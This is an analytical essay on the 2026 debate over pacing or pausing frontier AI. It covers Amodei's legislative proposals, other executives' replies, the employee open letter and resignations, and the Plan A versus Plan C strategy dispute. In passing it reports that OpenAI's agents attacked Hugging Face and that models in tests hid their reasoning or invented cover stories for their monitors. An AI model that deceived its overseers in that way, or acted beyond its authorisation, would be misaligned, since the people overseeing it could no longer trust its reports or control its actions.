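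Amodei's language may also make the third step harder. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study that found that negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, though the study didn't look at political leaders. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of promoting an AI cold war and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

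### How the other companies replied

Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier, and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support.

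Musk later said something quite different. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he says research is unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse but wouldn't address recursive self-improvement or accidents inside a lab, the two dangers that had convinced Amodei.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the most sceptical. He implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He apparently thought each company could decide for itself when to wait.

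On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures would limit what a company may train. Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, but by November he was asking Congress for binding law.

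### What Anthropic proposed and did in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay, with five principles for American legislation. He also described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishing risk reports |
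| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a licensed organisation, with power for the government to block releases, training and internal use | Testing models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outside evaluators similar to employees' access | Working with its first embedded evaluators |
| A speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help to improve future ones | Waiting 14 days, with an exception for safety work |
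| Pacing the frontier | No training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match | Delaying the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January |

Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the training delay.

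Amodei's proposals had become much stricter since June. He had wanted to let the government block the release of dangerous models, and now he wanted to let it stop companies from training them or using them internally. The change matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new rules.

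Anthropic also did more than it had promised. Under its February policy, it no longer had to pause if it lacked a significant lead, yet it delayed a training run when its American rivals were at most a few months behind. But it could resume whenever it judged its security and alignment good enough.

Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He preferred Anthropic's race to the top and gave a new example of it. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates might praise a practice just to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. The approach also works only for practices that matter to recruits,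 and many recruits want to work on the most capable models.

### How much time would the waiting periods buy?

A waiting period has the greatest effect when AI is speeding up its own development. Suppose one generation of AI takes six months to build, and each generation helps researchers build the next in half the time. Five generations take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 ≈ 11.6 months,

and however many generations follow, the total never reaches 12 months. If researchers must wait w months before using each new model, five generations take 11.6 + 4w months. This comes to about 13.5 months with Anthropic's 14-day wait, and between 19.5 and 23.5 months with a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. The fifth generation takes only 11 days to build, so by then nearly all the time goes on waiting. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

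The real effect would be smaller because researchers can keep working during the wait with the help of older models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from a detailed model of AI progress, which produces a wide range of possible results. Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI could automate AI research.

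| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. His estimate for the shorter wait assumes that Anthropic's practice continues the whole time AI is taking over research.

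He expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial". Both descriptions can be fair. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so six weeks can set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors. But its researchers can continue their experiments during the delay, so it barely slows AI progress.

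### Lifland's and Mowshowitz's criticisms

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time developers need. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads him as implying that America could achieve this mostly by slowing down at home. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a safe outcome probably requires an international agreement. Amodei's domestic laws might be enough if alignment needs only a few more months of careful work, but they would only delay the problem slightly if it needs a decade.

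Mowshowitz thinks Amodei should explain why he believes careful developers can build superintelligence safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him. Mowshowitz sees no reason to trust that Anthropic would notice the problem and then stop. As with the promise in OpenAI's Charter, the company that would have to make the sacrifice also decides when to make it.

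He also asks Amodei to say whether a pause would be good if every relevant developer joined. Only one of Amodei's objections to pausing, the fear that authoritarian states will build AI first, depends on some countries refusing to join. If AI's benefits and his confidence in building it safely are enough reason not to pause, Amodei should oppose even a global pause that everyone observed. But in September he listed a full pause as the most ambitious level of agreement with China, so he seemed to think one could be worth having. Perhaps he would want one only if the danger became much clearer, but he doesn't say so in the November essay.

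Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts they would have much force. A company that doesn't take risk reports seriously can write one that looks good but has little substance. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and kept another for its own decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given embedded evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

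### Are the companies asking for rules that suit them?

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets the government to write rules that benefit it. In 1971 George Stigler argued that regulation usually serves the industry it regulates. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and the New Indian Express uses the theory of regulatory capture to answer that they can seek regulation that bankrupts someone else.

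Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a start-up that makes AI videos, made this charge against the November essay. Because frontier labs can afford "armies of lawyers", he expects them to help write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films.

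In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. He agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and notes that Anthropic is winning it while preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns can't be reconciled with his financial interests. He doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself, so he wants stronger public regulation. Le Pogam, by contrast, fears that regulation would give the leading companies and officials too much power.

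The details of Amodei's proposals give mixed evidence about whether they are meant to protect Anthropic from competition. Companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could act as a cartel and avoid the expense of competing. Mandatory testing also costs a small company a larger share of its income. But the speed limit would mainly restrict the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, and help others catch up. A company seeking protection also would not normally ask to remain liable for harm after obeying the rules.

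A good rule can be profitable for the company that proposes it, so Anthropic's motives don't show whether a speed limit would make AI safer. But they are a reason for Congress to let others write the details, and one reason to look at what Anthropic did when caution cost it money. The company delayed a training run and held back releases, but kept its plans to sell shares on schedule.

### Who supports a treaty?

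Hassabis has come closest to supporting a treaty. In 2025 he proposed an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, an inspectorate like the IAEA, and a wider body in which many countries would help decide how to use AI. At Davos in January 2026 he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. The protesters set the same condition, but it allows Google to continue until everyone else agrees. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

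OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki is more specific about what should stop. He wants capability limits, which could keep everyone below superintelligence for a long time if the safety work proved difficult. But these limits would come from an agreement among developers, not a treaty. OpenAI's leaders went further in 2023, when they called for an international authority that could inspect and restrict companies.

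| Who | Position by December 2026 | Support for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Would back a pause that everyone joined, and wants international inspectors | Yes, in principle |
| Amodei | Wants American law first, and verifiable limits agreed with China if possible | For some limits, but not for a pause |
| Pachocki | Wants developers to agree on capability limits tied to progress in safety | Not stated |
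| Altman | Supports pacing and embedded evaluators | An international agency in 2023, but nothing as specific in his reply to Amodei |
| Musk | Agrees with Amodei but doubts that research will slow down | Not stated |
| Zuckerberg | Sees no need for the whole industry to slow down | No |

All six lead or help lead companies that were still developing frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work, but no company had bound itself to stop training under conditions that an outside party could enforce.

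## What do employees, researchers and funders think?

The chief executives publish essays about slowing down, but it is harder to find out what their employees think. The best evidence is an open letter that more than a thousand of them signed in July 2026. Some employees have also resigned publicly, and others have spoken to journalists, mostly anonymously.

### What the July letter asked for

"Pacing the Frontier" is a few paragraphs long. Its signers wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said the world might therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow them all down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools,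 but didn't say what the tools would be or when anyone should use them.

This wording let people who disagree about a pause sign the same letter. Mowshowitz points out that the drafters also wrote "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and didn't describe the full scale of the danger. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause".

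Some signers wanted something close to a treaty. Seventy left public comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather people planned it than improvised it in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, worried that many proposals for a pause would put AI in too few hands.

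They could all sign because the tools would be useful whichever of them was right. A treaty can't work until inspectors can check compliance, and people who doubt that inspectors will ever be able to do this have a reason to find out whether it's possible.

### What a signature shows

The letter had 1,134 signers when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* soon reported more than 1,290. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, found 1,324 on 2 August. By September the total was nearly 1,400, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. About four-fifths of these signers had joined by the first day, so the organisers probably recruited most of them privately.

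Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's estimate of how many employees signed at each company. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The figure for DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the Google employees on the list work elsewhere in the company, such as in its cloud business. The list also includes recruiters and salespeople, so it isn't a count of researchers.

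These percentages are minimums, because the employees who didn't sign include people who agreed with the request and people who never saw it, as well as people who opposed it. Support at Anthropic could be anywhere from 9.8% to nearly everyone. The table also doesn't prove that Anthropic's employees worry three times as much as OpenAI's. More of them may have signed because their chief executive did, or because the organisers had more friends there.

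Anthropic and OpenAI employees could sign the letter without defying their employers. Both companies endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. In 2024, by contrast, 13 current and former lab employees publicly asked the companies to stop using agreements that prevented staff from criticising them. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. Even so, 267 of the 2026 letter's first 1,134 signers, about a quarter, withheld their names, so they either saw some risk in signing openly or valued their privacy.

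The signatories therefore wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but they did not necessarily want a slowdown in July 2026, and they might not support a treaty.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the letter and then resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had done research at the two companies for three years, only the last four months of them at Anthropic.

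The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* gives Coxon's explanation of why people keep building AI. He thought many of OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but they believed that if they didn't get there first, someone less careful would. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble". He was optimistic about pacing agreements between American labs, but thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

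He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared it would in future, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He didn't claim to have witnessed misconduct, so his resignation is evidence of what he expected to happen.

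Two Anthropic researchers who lead safety work, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Neither resigned with Coxon, so people who share this fear can still disagree about whether to keep building AI.

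Many colleagues already held similar views. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. The reporters spoke to a dozen employees of several AI companies, and six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. That week, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

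Others had left before Coxon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported two more departures in one week in February. These are small numbers for companies that employ tens of thousands of people. Resigning is a sacrifice, so it is good evidence that a person is sincere, but we can't infer much from it about how many colleagues agree.

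### Stop releasing, or stop training?

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that in some tests, models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this. Others wanted the companies to use new models only internally, or to stop training them altogether.

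These demands address different dangers. Holding back a release prevents misuse but not accidents inside the lab, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Employees who mainly fear losing control of AI therefore have more reason to want training stopped. Internal use would also leave the strongest AI in very few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had warned in his comment on the July letter that rules covering only public models could do this.

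Mills didn't say how many sources held each view. By Trask's figures the two companies have about 16,000 employees, so even 30 sources who all worked there would be only about one in 500. People who talk to a journalist about safety are also unlikely to be typical. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, Amodei confirmed some of the reporting, namely that Anthropic had delayed releases and a training run. That doesn't show how many of its employees wanted more.

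Some of Mills's sources felt that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. Marks had said the opposite in September: in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both could be right if executives are frightened but carry on with their work, and employees take this as a sign that the executives don't understand the risks.

### The missing surveys

A survey could settle some of these questions, but the existing ones don't help much. In the 2023 survey, researchers at top AI conferences disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They answered long before the Hugging Face attack, and most of them don't specialise in alignment. We also can't infer people's views on a pause from their estimates of the risk, since people as worried as Amodei can still oppose one.

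No reliable public figure exists for how many effective altruists or alignment researchers would support a pause. The claim that most of EA belongs to the racing camp came from one forum user's impression. Participants in the 2023 debate week on a pause were chosen to represent different views, so counting them would not give a reliable figure either. Pollsters have done more to measure the general public's views, as in the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence.

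Effective altruists have also disagreed about how to campaign, which makes their views on a pause harder to judge. The writer Jasmine Sun told ChinaTalk that the more technocratic parts of the AI safety community had hesitated to work with politicians like Bernie Sanders or broadcasters like Tucker Carlson, and had wondered whether a mass movement would be destructive. Someone with these doubts could avoid a protest while agreeing with all its demands.

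A useful survey would draw a random sample from a full list of people, such as a lab's research staff or everyone who attended an EA conference, and promise them anonymity. It would also need separate questions about stopping alone and stopping together:

- Should your company or country stop training more capable models even if no other does?
- Should it stop if all the others do and inspectors can check?
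- Should the United States start negotiating such an agreement now?
- If China refuses, what should the United States do?

A single question about "a pause" would mix up these answers.

### Money, jobs and friends

Effective altruists helped fund the companies that many of them now fear. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Rationalists and effective altruists later invested in Anthropic. A group that wants to campaign against these companies may therefore have to ask people who once supported the companies for money.

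The ties are also personal. Karnofsky, who had disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025. Readers can take such ties into account only if writers disclose them, and many friendships between funders, researchers and lab staff probably go undisclosed.

Many lab employees also own part of their company. Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before they receive any shares, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, so he could still profit if the industry he criticised did well.

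Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November. Its prospectus named "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. This disclosure is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because companies have legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong.

### Is the community biased?

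Critics draw opposite conclusions from these ties. Some, like the reader who questioned Karnofsky's motives in 2023, think money and friendship make effective altruists too willing to let the labs build AI.

Others think the fear of AI serves the labs. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the same charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's November plan as Le Pogam did. On this view, safety groups make the labs' preferred rules appear to have independent support. The groups may also benefit, as METR would gain work and influence if the law required embedded evaluators. The charge is much less plausible against groups that want a halt, such as MIRI, whose draft would ban the training runs the labs' business depends on.

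Following the same employees over time would be a good way to test for bias. If owning shares changes people's minds, employees should become more opposed to a pause as they receive shares and less opposed after they sell them. Marks's remark is slight evidence against such bias, because he found senior employees more worried, and they usually own more shares. But money could influence what people recommend without making them less worried. An employee might put the risk of extinction at 20% and still find reasons why their own company should be the one to build superintelligence.

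Selection could produce the same pattern even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees want it to stop training. If 50 of them resign, the share who want to stop falls from 20% to about 16%. People who want to stop are also less likely to apply. To separate selection from bias, researchers would have to survey applicants before they joined and keep surveying those who left.

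Sincere beliefs should respond to events, so if lab employees and outsiders with no financial stake became equally worried after the Hugging Face attack, the evidence probably persuaded both. But employees also see models that outsiders don't. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that the commentator Andrew Curran thought attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to change in June, partly because of what they saw in internal tests. So if employees and outsiders disagree, the employees might be biased, or they might know more.

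The stock market offers a rough test of the claim that companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors. Employees who own shares profit if their warnings raise the share price and lose money if they lower it. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares first fell below their initial price on the morning Mills's November article appeared. One morning's trading can't show what caused the fall, but Anthropic's share price after future warnings might.

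## What should be done if no agreement comes in time?

Many people who want a global pause don't expect one soon, and there may not be much time left to get one. After METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up AI research, many forecasters expected advanced AI much sooner, according to Mowshowitz. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expects runaway self-improvement in 2027. Mowshowitz thought people had changed their forecasts too much and told his readers to be ready for a 2029 that still looked mostly normal.

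That autumn, people who preferred a global pause argued about what to do without one. Some wanted careful developers to continue and use any lead they had to work on safety, while others wanted them to stop immediately, whatever their rivals did.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out what to do depending on whether governments and companies are willing to do a great deal about AI risk or almost nothing.

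| Plan | Who cooperates | Time for safety work | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, closely | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI improves slowly and under control |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick handover to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company that offers little support | Less than in Plan C | Reducing the worst risks with a limited share of the company's compute |

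In Plan C's handover, AI systems take over work people had been doing, including safety research. Greenblatt warns that the handover could be "janky" because the company would be in a hurry. He also describes a Plan E, for a world with even less political will.

Greenblatt later helped write a much more detailed version of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it the least bad plan it knows of. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would ban superintelligence with no end date.

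Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* lists the full set of plans as A to D and S. One version of Plan S would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. That would make frontier training much harder, but it could also make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a lot if other countries had none, whereas it would gain little if they still had millions.

One EA Forum reader thought much of *AI 2040* was too strange to persuade politicians, but Scott Alexander welcomed it warmly. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he asked what it would take to tell our children honestly "that we rose to the occasion". So although he attacked some of the people campaigning to stop AI three months later, he still agreed with them about the best outcome.

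### Alexander's case for a fallback

On 31 October 2026 Alexander published *Against SURA*, which reduced the plans to two. His Plan A covers everything that works towards a global pause, including Plan S. His Plan C covers everything else, from an American government with a three-year lead to a small team asking its reluctant company for chips. Someone could reasonably think the government's chances were good and the team's terrible.

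According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks people should try for Plan A but that it probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes depend on Plan C. He therefore wants people to support Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and considers this the community's traditional strategy.

Effective altruists leaned heavily towards Plan C until the pause debates of 2023. *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a talk from that year, illustrates the change. The speaker estimated a 10–20% risk of an AI takeover under his plan. He later wrote that he had lost sight of how "objectively terrible" this was, partly because his estimate used to be far higher. Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, made him see it. Barnes was developing safety standards for AI labs, and he doubted that a plan like his could meet them.

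By 2026 Alexander thought that many people had stopped caring about the fallback at all. He named their position "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA, and gave it three parts:

- A company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it.
- Its employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors.
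- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI, even if other countries continue.

He added that SURA's supporters had no plan for what to do if the race went on anyway.

Alexander thinks SURA damages Plan C. Plan A needs a worried public, well-informed politicians and verification technology, but Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. If those companies close and those employees resign, the remaining developers will be the ones least likely to stop when AI becomes dangerous. He believes SURA makes sense only if some of the following are true: alignment is nearly hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing is wrong in itself; racing wastes valuable time; and resignations help to win a pause. He thinks SURA makes even Plan A less likely.

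### How two companies could burn a lead

Suppose there are two careful AI companies, A and B, and a careless one, C. At their present pace, A will build the first dangerous model on 1 March 2027, B will match it on 1 April, and C will match it on 1 September. A and B agree in advance to stop together when A builds that model.

From 1 March neither company tries to make its models more capable. They move their engineers and chips to alignment, test A's model, share what they find and retrain the model. In late August, just before C catches up, they release the safest version they have, having used up their joint lead of six months. This plan extends the 2023 idea of a surgical pause from one company to two.

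The relevant lead is over the first developer who refuses to stop. If B broke the agreement, A would have a lead of only one month. We can also use this example to compare Plan C with SURA.

| Who closes in January 2027 | First dangerous model | Time a careful company has to study it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 March, at A | 6 months |
| A only | 1 April, at B | 5 months |
| A and B | 1 September, at C | None |

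If A closes by itself, the fallback loses a month. If A and B both close, it loses everything, which is what Alexander fears. But then nobody has a dangerous model until September, so governments have six more months to reach an agreement. They might have longer, because C would have nobody to copy, or less time if C hired A's and B's engineers.

A and B have to choose between six months of safety research on a dangerous model and roughly six months in which no such model exists. People who expect AI to help solve alignment quickly would prefer the research, while people who think alignment will take decades would prefer to give politicians more time, even if the politicians probably won't use it.

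### Mowshowitz's reply on strategy

Mowshowitz accepts more of Alexander's argument than the tone of his reply suggests. He agrees that much of the hope depends on Plan C and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone followed SURA completely.

But he denies that this tells any particular person what to do. The world should work on both plans, but a single group can choose to work on just one, and a single resignation doesn't close a company. He thinks reasonable forms of SURA probably help Plan C too, though he is unsure. The example above partly supports him, since the first company's departure lost one month and the second's lost five. But supporters of SURA tell every careful company to stop, so they should be willing to defend what would happen if all of them did.

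Mowshowitz also denies that effective altruists and rationalists have reached a consensus for SURA. He thinks even a weak version, which allows for some fallback, is a minority position, and that few people hold the full version. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, similarly observe that both alignment and slowing AI down already receive substantial money and effort. Nobody has a reliable survey, so Alexander may be right about the people he talks to. But many members of the community still go to work at Anthropic, so the community clearly hasn't agreed to tell them all to leave.

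### Is it wrong to build it at all?

Mowshowitz's other objection is moral. Deontologists believe some acts are wrong whatever their results. He isn't a deontologist, but he says building something that might kill everyone "seems rather deontologically evil". He accepts that a person might weigh the consequences and do it anyway, as long as they don't pretend it is fine.

Alexander compared building frontier AI with using it, since customers also help pay for the race. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because one more subscription makes a tiny economic difference, whereas an engineer's whole job may be to make a dangerous technology work. He also rejects the argument that someone else would do the work if the engineer didn't, because people could excuse almost any wrong that way.

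Vitalik appeals to Alexander's own argument from the 2010s that people should settle disputes by methods that favour whoever is right, such as logical debate, rather than methods that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. Vitalik thinks racing is like violence, because every company can believe that it is the careful one. He also thinks AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area have begun to look after a small coalition of allies instead of a large one, and he has some sympathy for the Chinese labs and others who release models that anyone can download. He has only medium confidence in all this.

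His worry has some historical support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both started as the careful alternative and each became another competitor in the race.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he, too, wanted bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. Likewise, he dislikes both American parties but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

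Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what makes AI different. He imagines drug cartels arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A second group then arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another example, he works at an AI safety company that starts building a doomsday device, on the grounds that its staff are better people and slightly more careful than its competitor's. He asks whether he should stay, or quit and condemn the company just as he would its competitor.

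Pace's and Alexander's analogies are about different questions. In Pace's, the Mexican government can arrest both groups, so the case is about how a government should treat a company that joins a race for good reasons. Employees have no such power, and neither do companies whose rivals ignore them. Alexander's examples suit them better, but only if bargaining has failed. In December 2026 bargaining had hardly begun, and the careful companies hadn't agreed to a pause even among themselves.

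Another difference is that a careful AI company might accidentally kill everyone, including the people it meant to protect, whereas Ukraine's army is unlikely to destroy Ukraine while defending it. The lesser-evil argument works if the company's model would be much safer than a rival's, but if both would probably be fatal, Pace's doomsday device is the better comparison. The moral argument therefore depends heavily on the factual question of how much a careful developer could achieve in a few months.

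### Would companies stop at the brink?

Plan C requires companies to stop when continuing looks most profitable. Anthropic has the best record to judge by. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says that at many points the company gave up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

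Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei's October statement that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of its several-month lead by doing so. That four-month delay is about as long as Plan C would require. But Anthropic delayed a release, which is easier than stopping research because a company can keep learning from a model it doesn't sell.

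The delay to Anthropic's next training run is closer to what Plan C requires, and the company used it well. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving model capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and started training sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes them harder to steal.

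Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because they never saw the original schedule. It still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the products that currently bring in money came out as usual. Anthropic released one model in September and two more ten days before it listed its shares.

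The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A six-month stop that kept the company from selling the most valuable product in its history would test investors far more severely than the six-week delay did.

A joint stop also requires another company to agree. Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Both companies could use such a limit to decide when to stop. But Amodei proposed rules for Congress to enforce, while OpenAI proposed a principle, and neither had promised to stop at a particular level if the other did.

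### Would they recognise it?

In comments on the EA Forum, Alexander says he assumes a slow takeoff, in which improvements as large as a new GPT version arrive every few months for about a year before they start arriving every few days, if they ever do. Companies would then see several big jumps coming and could prepare to stop.

Even on this assumption, the timing is difficult. If each generation of AI halves the time needed to build the next, a company that waits for one more generation to be sure has half as long to react. Experts looking at much the same evidence also disagree by years about when the danger will arrive. Rival companies are unlikely to agree on it to within a few weeks, especially when whichever of them believed the danger was further off could make more money.

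A and B would also have to know how far behind C was. If they estimate six months but the gap could be anywhere from four to eight, they can safely count on only four. Labs often keep their best models private, so C might be closer than it looks. C might also steal A's model, which would erase the lead.

Stopping earlier reduces the danger of missing the brink, but A and B would then study a weaker model, and C would overtake them sooner. Plan C therefore makes the most sense to people who think that the last few months before the brink are the most useful for research and that developers can reliably tell when those months have come.

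### Would a few months be enough?

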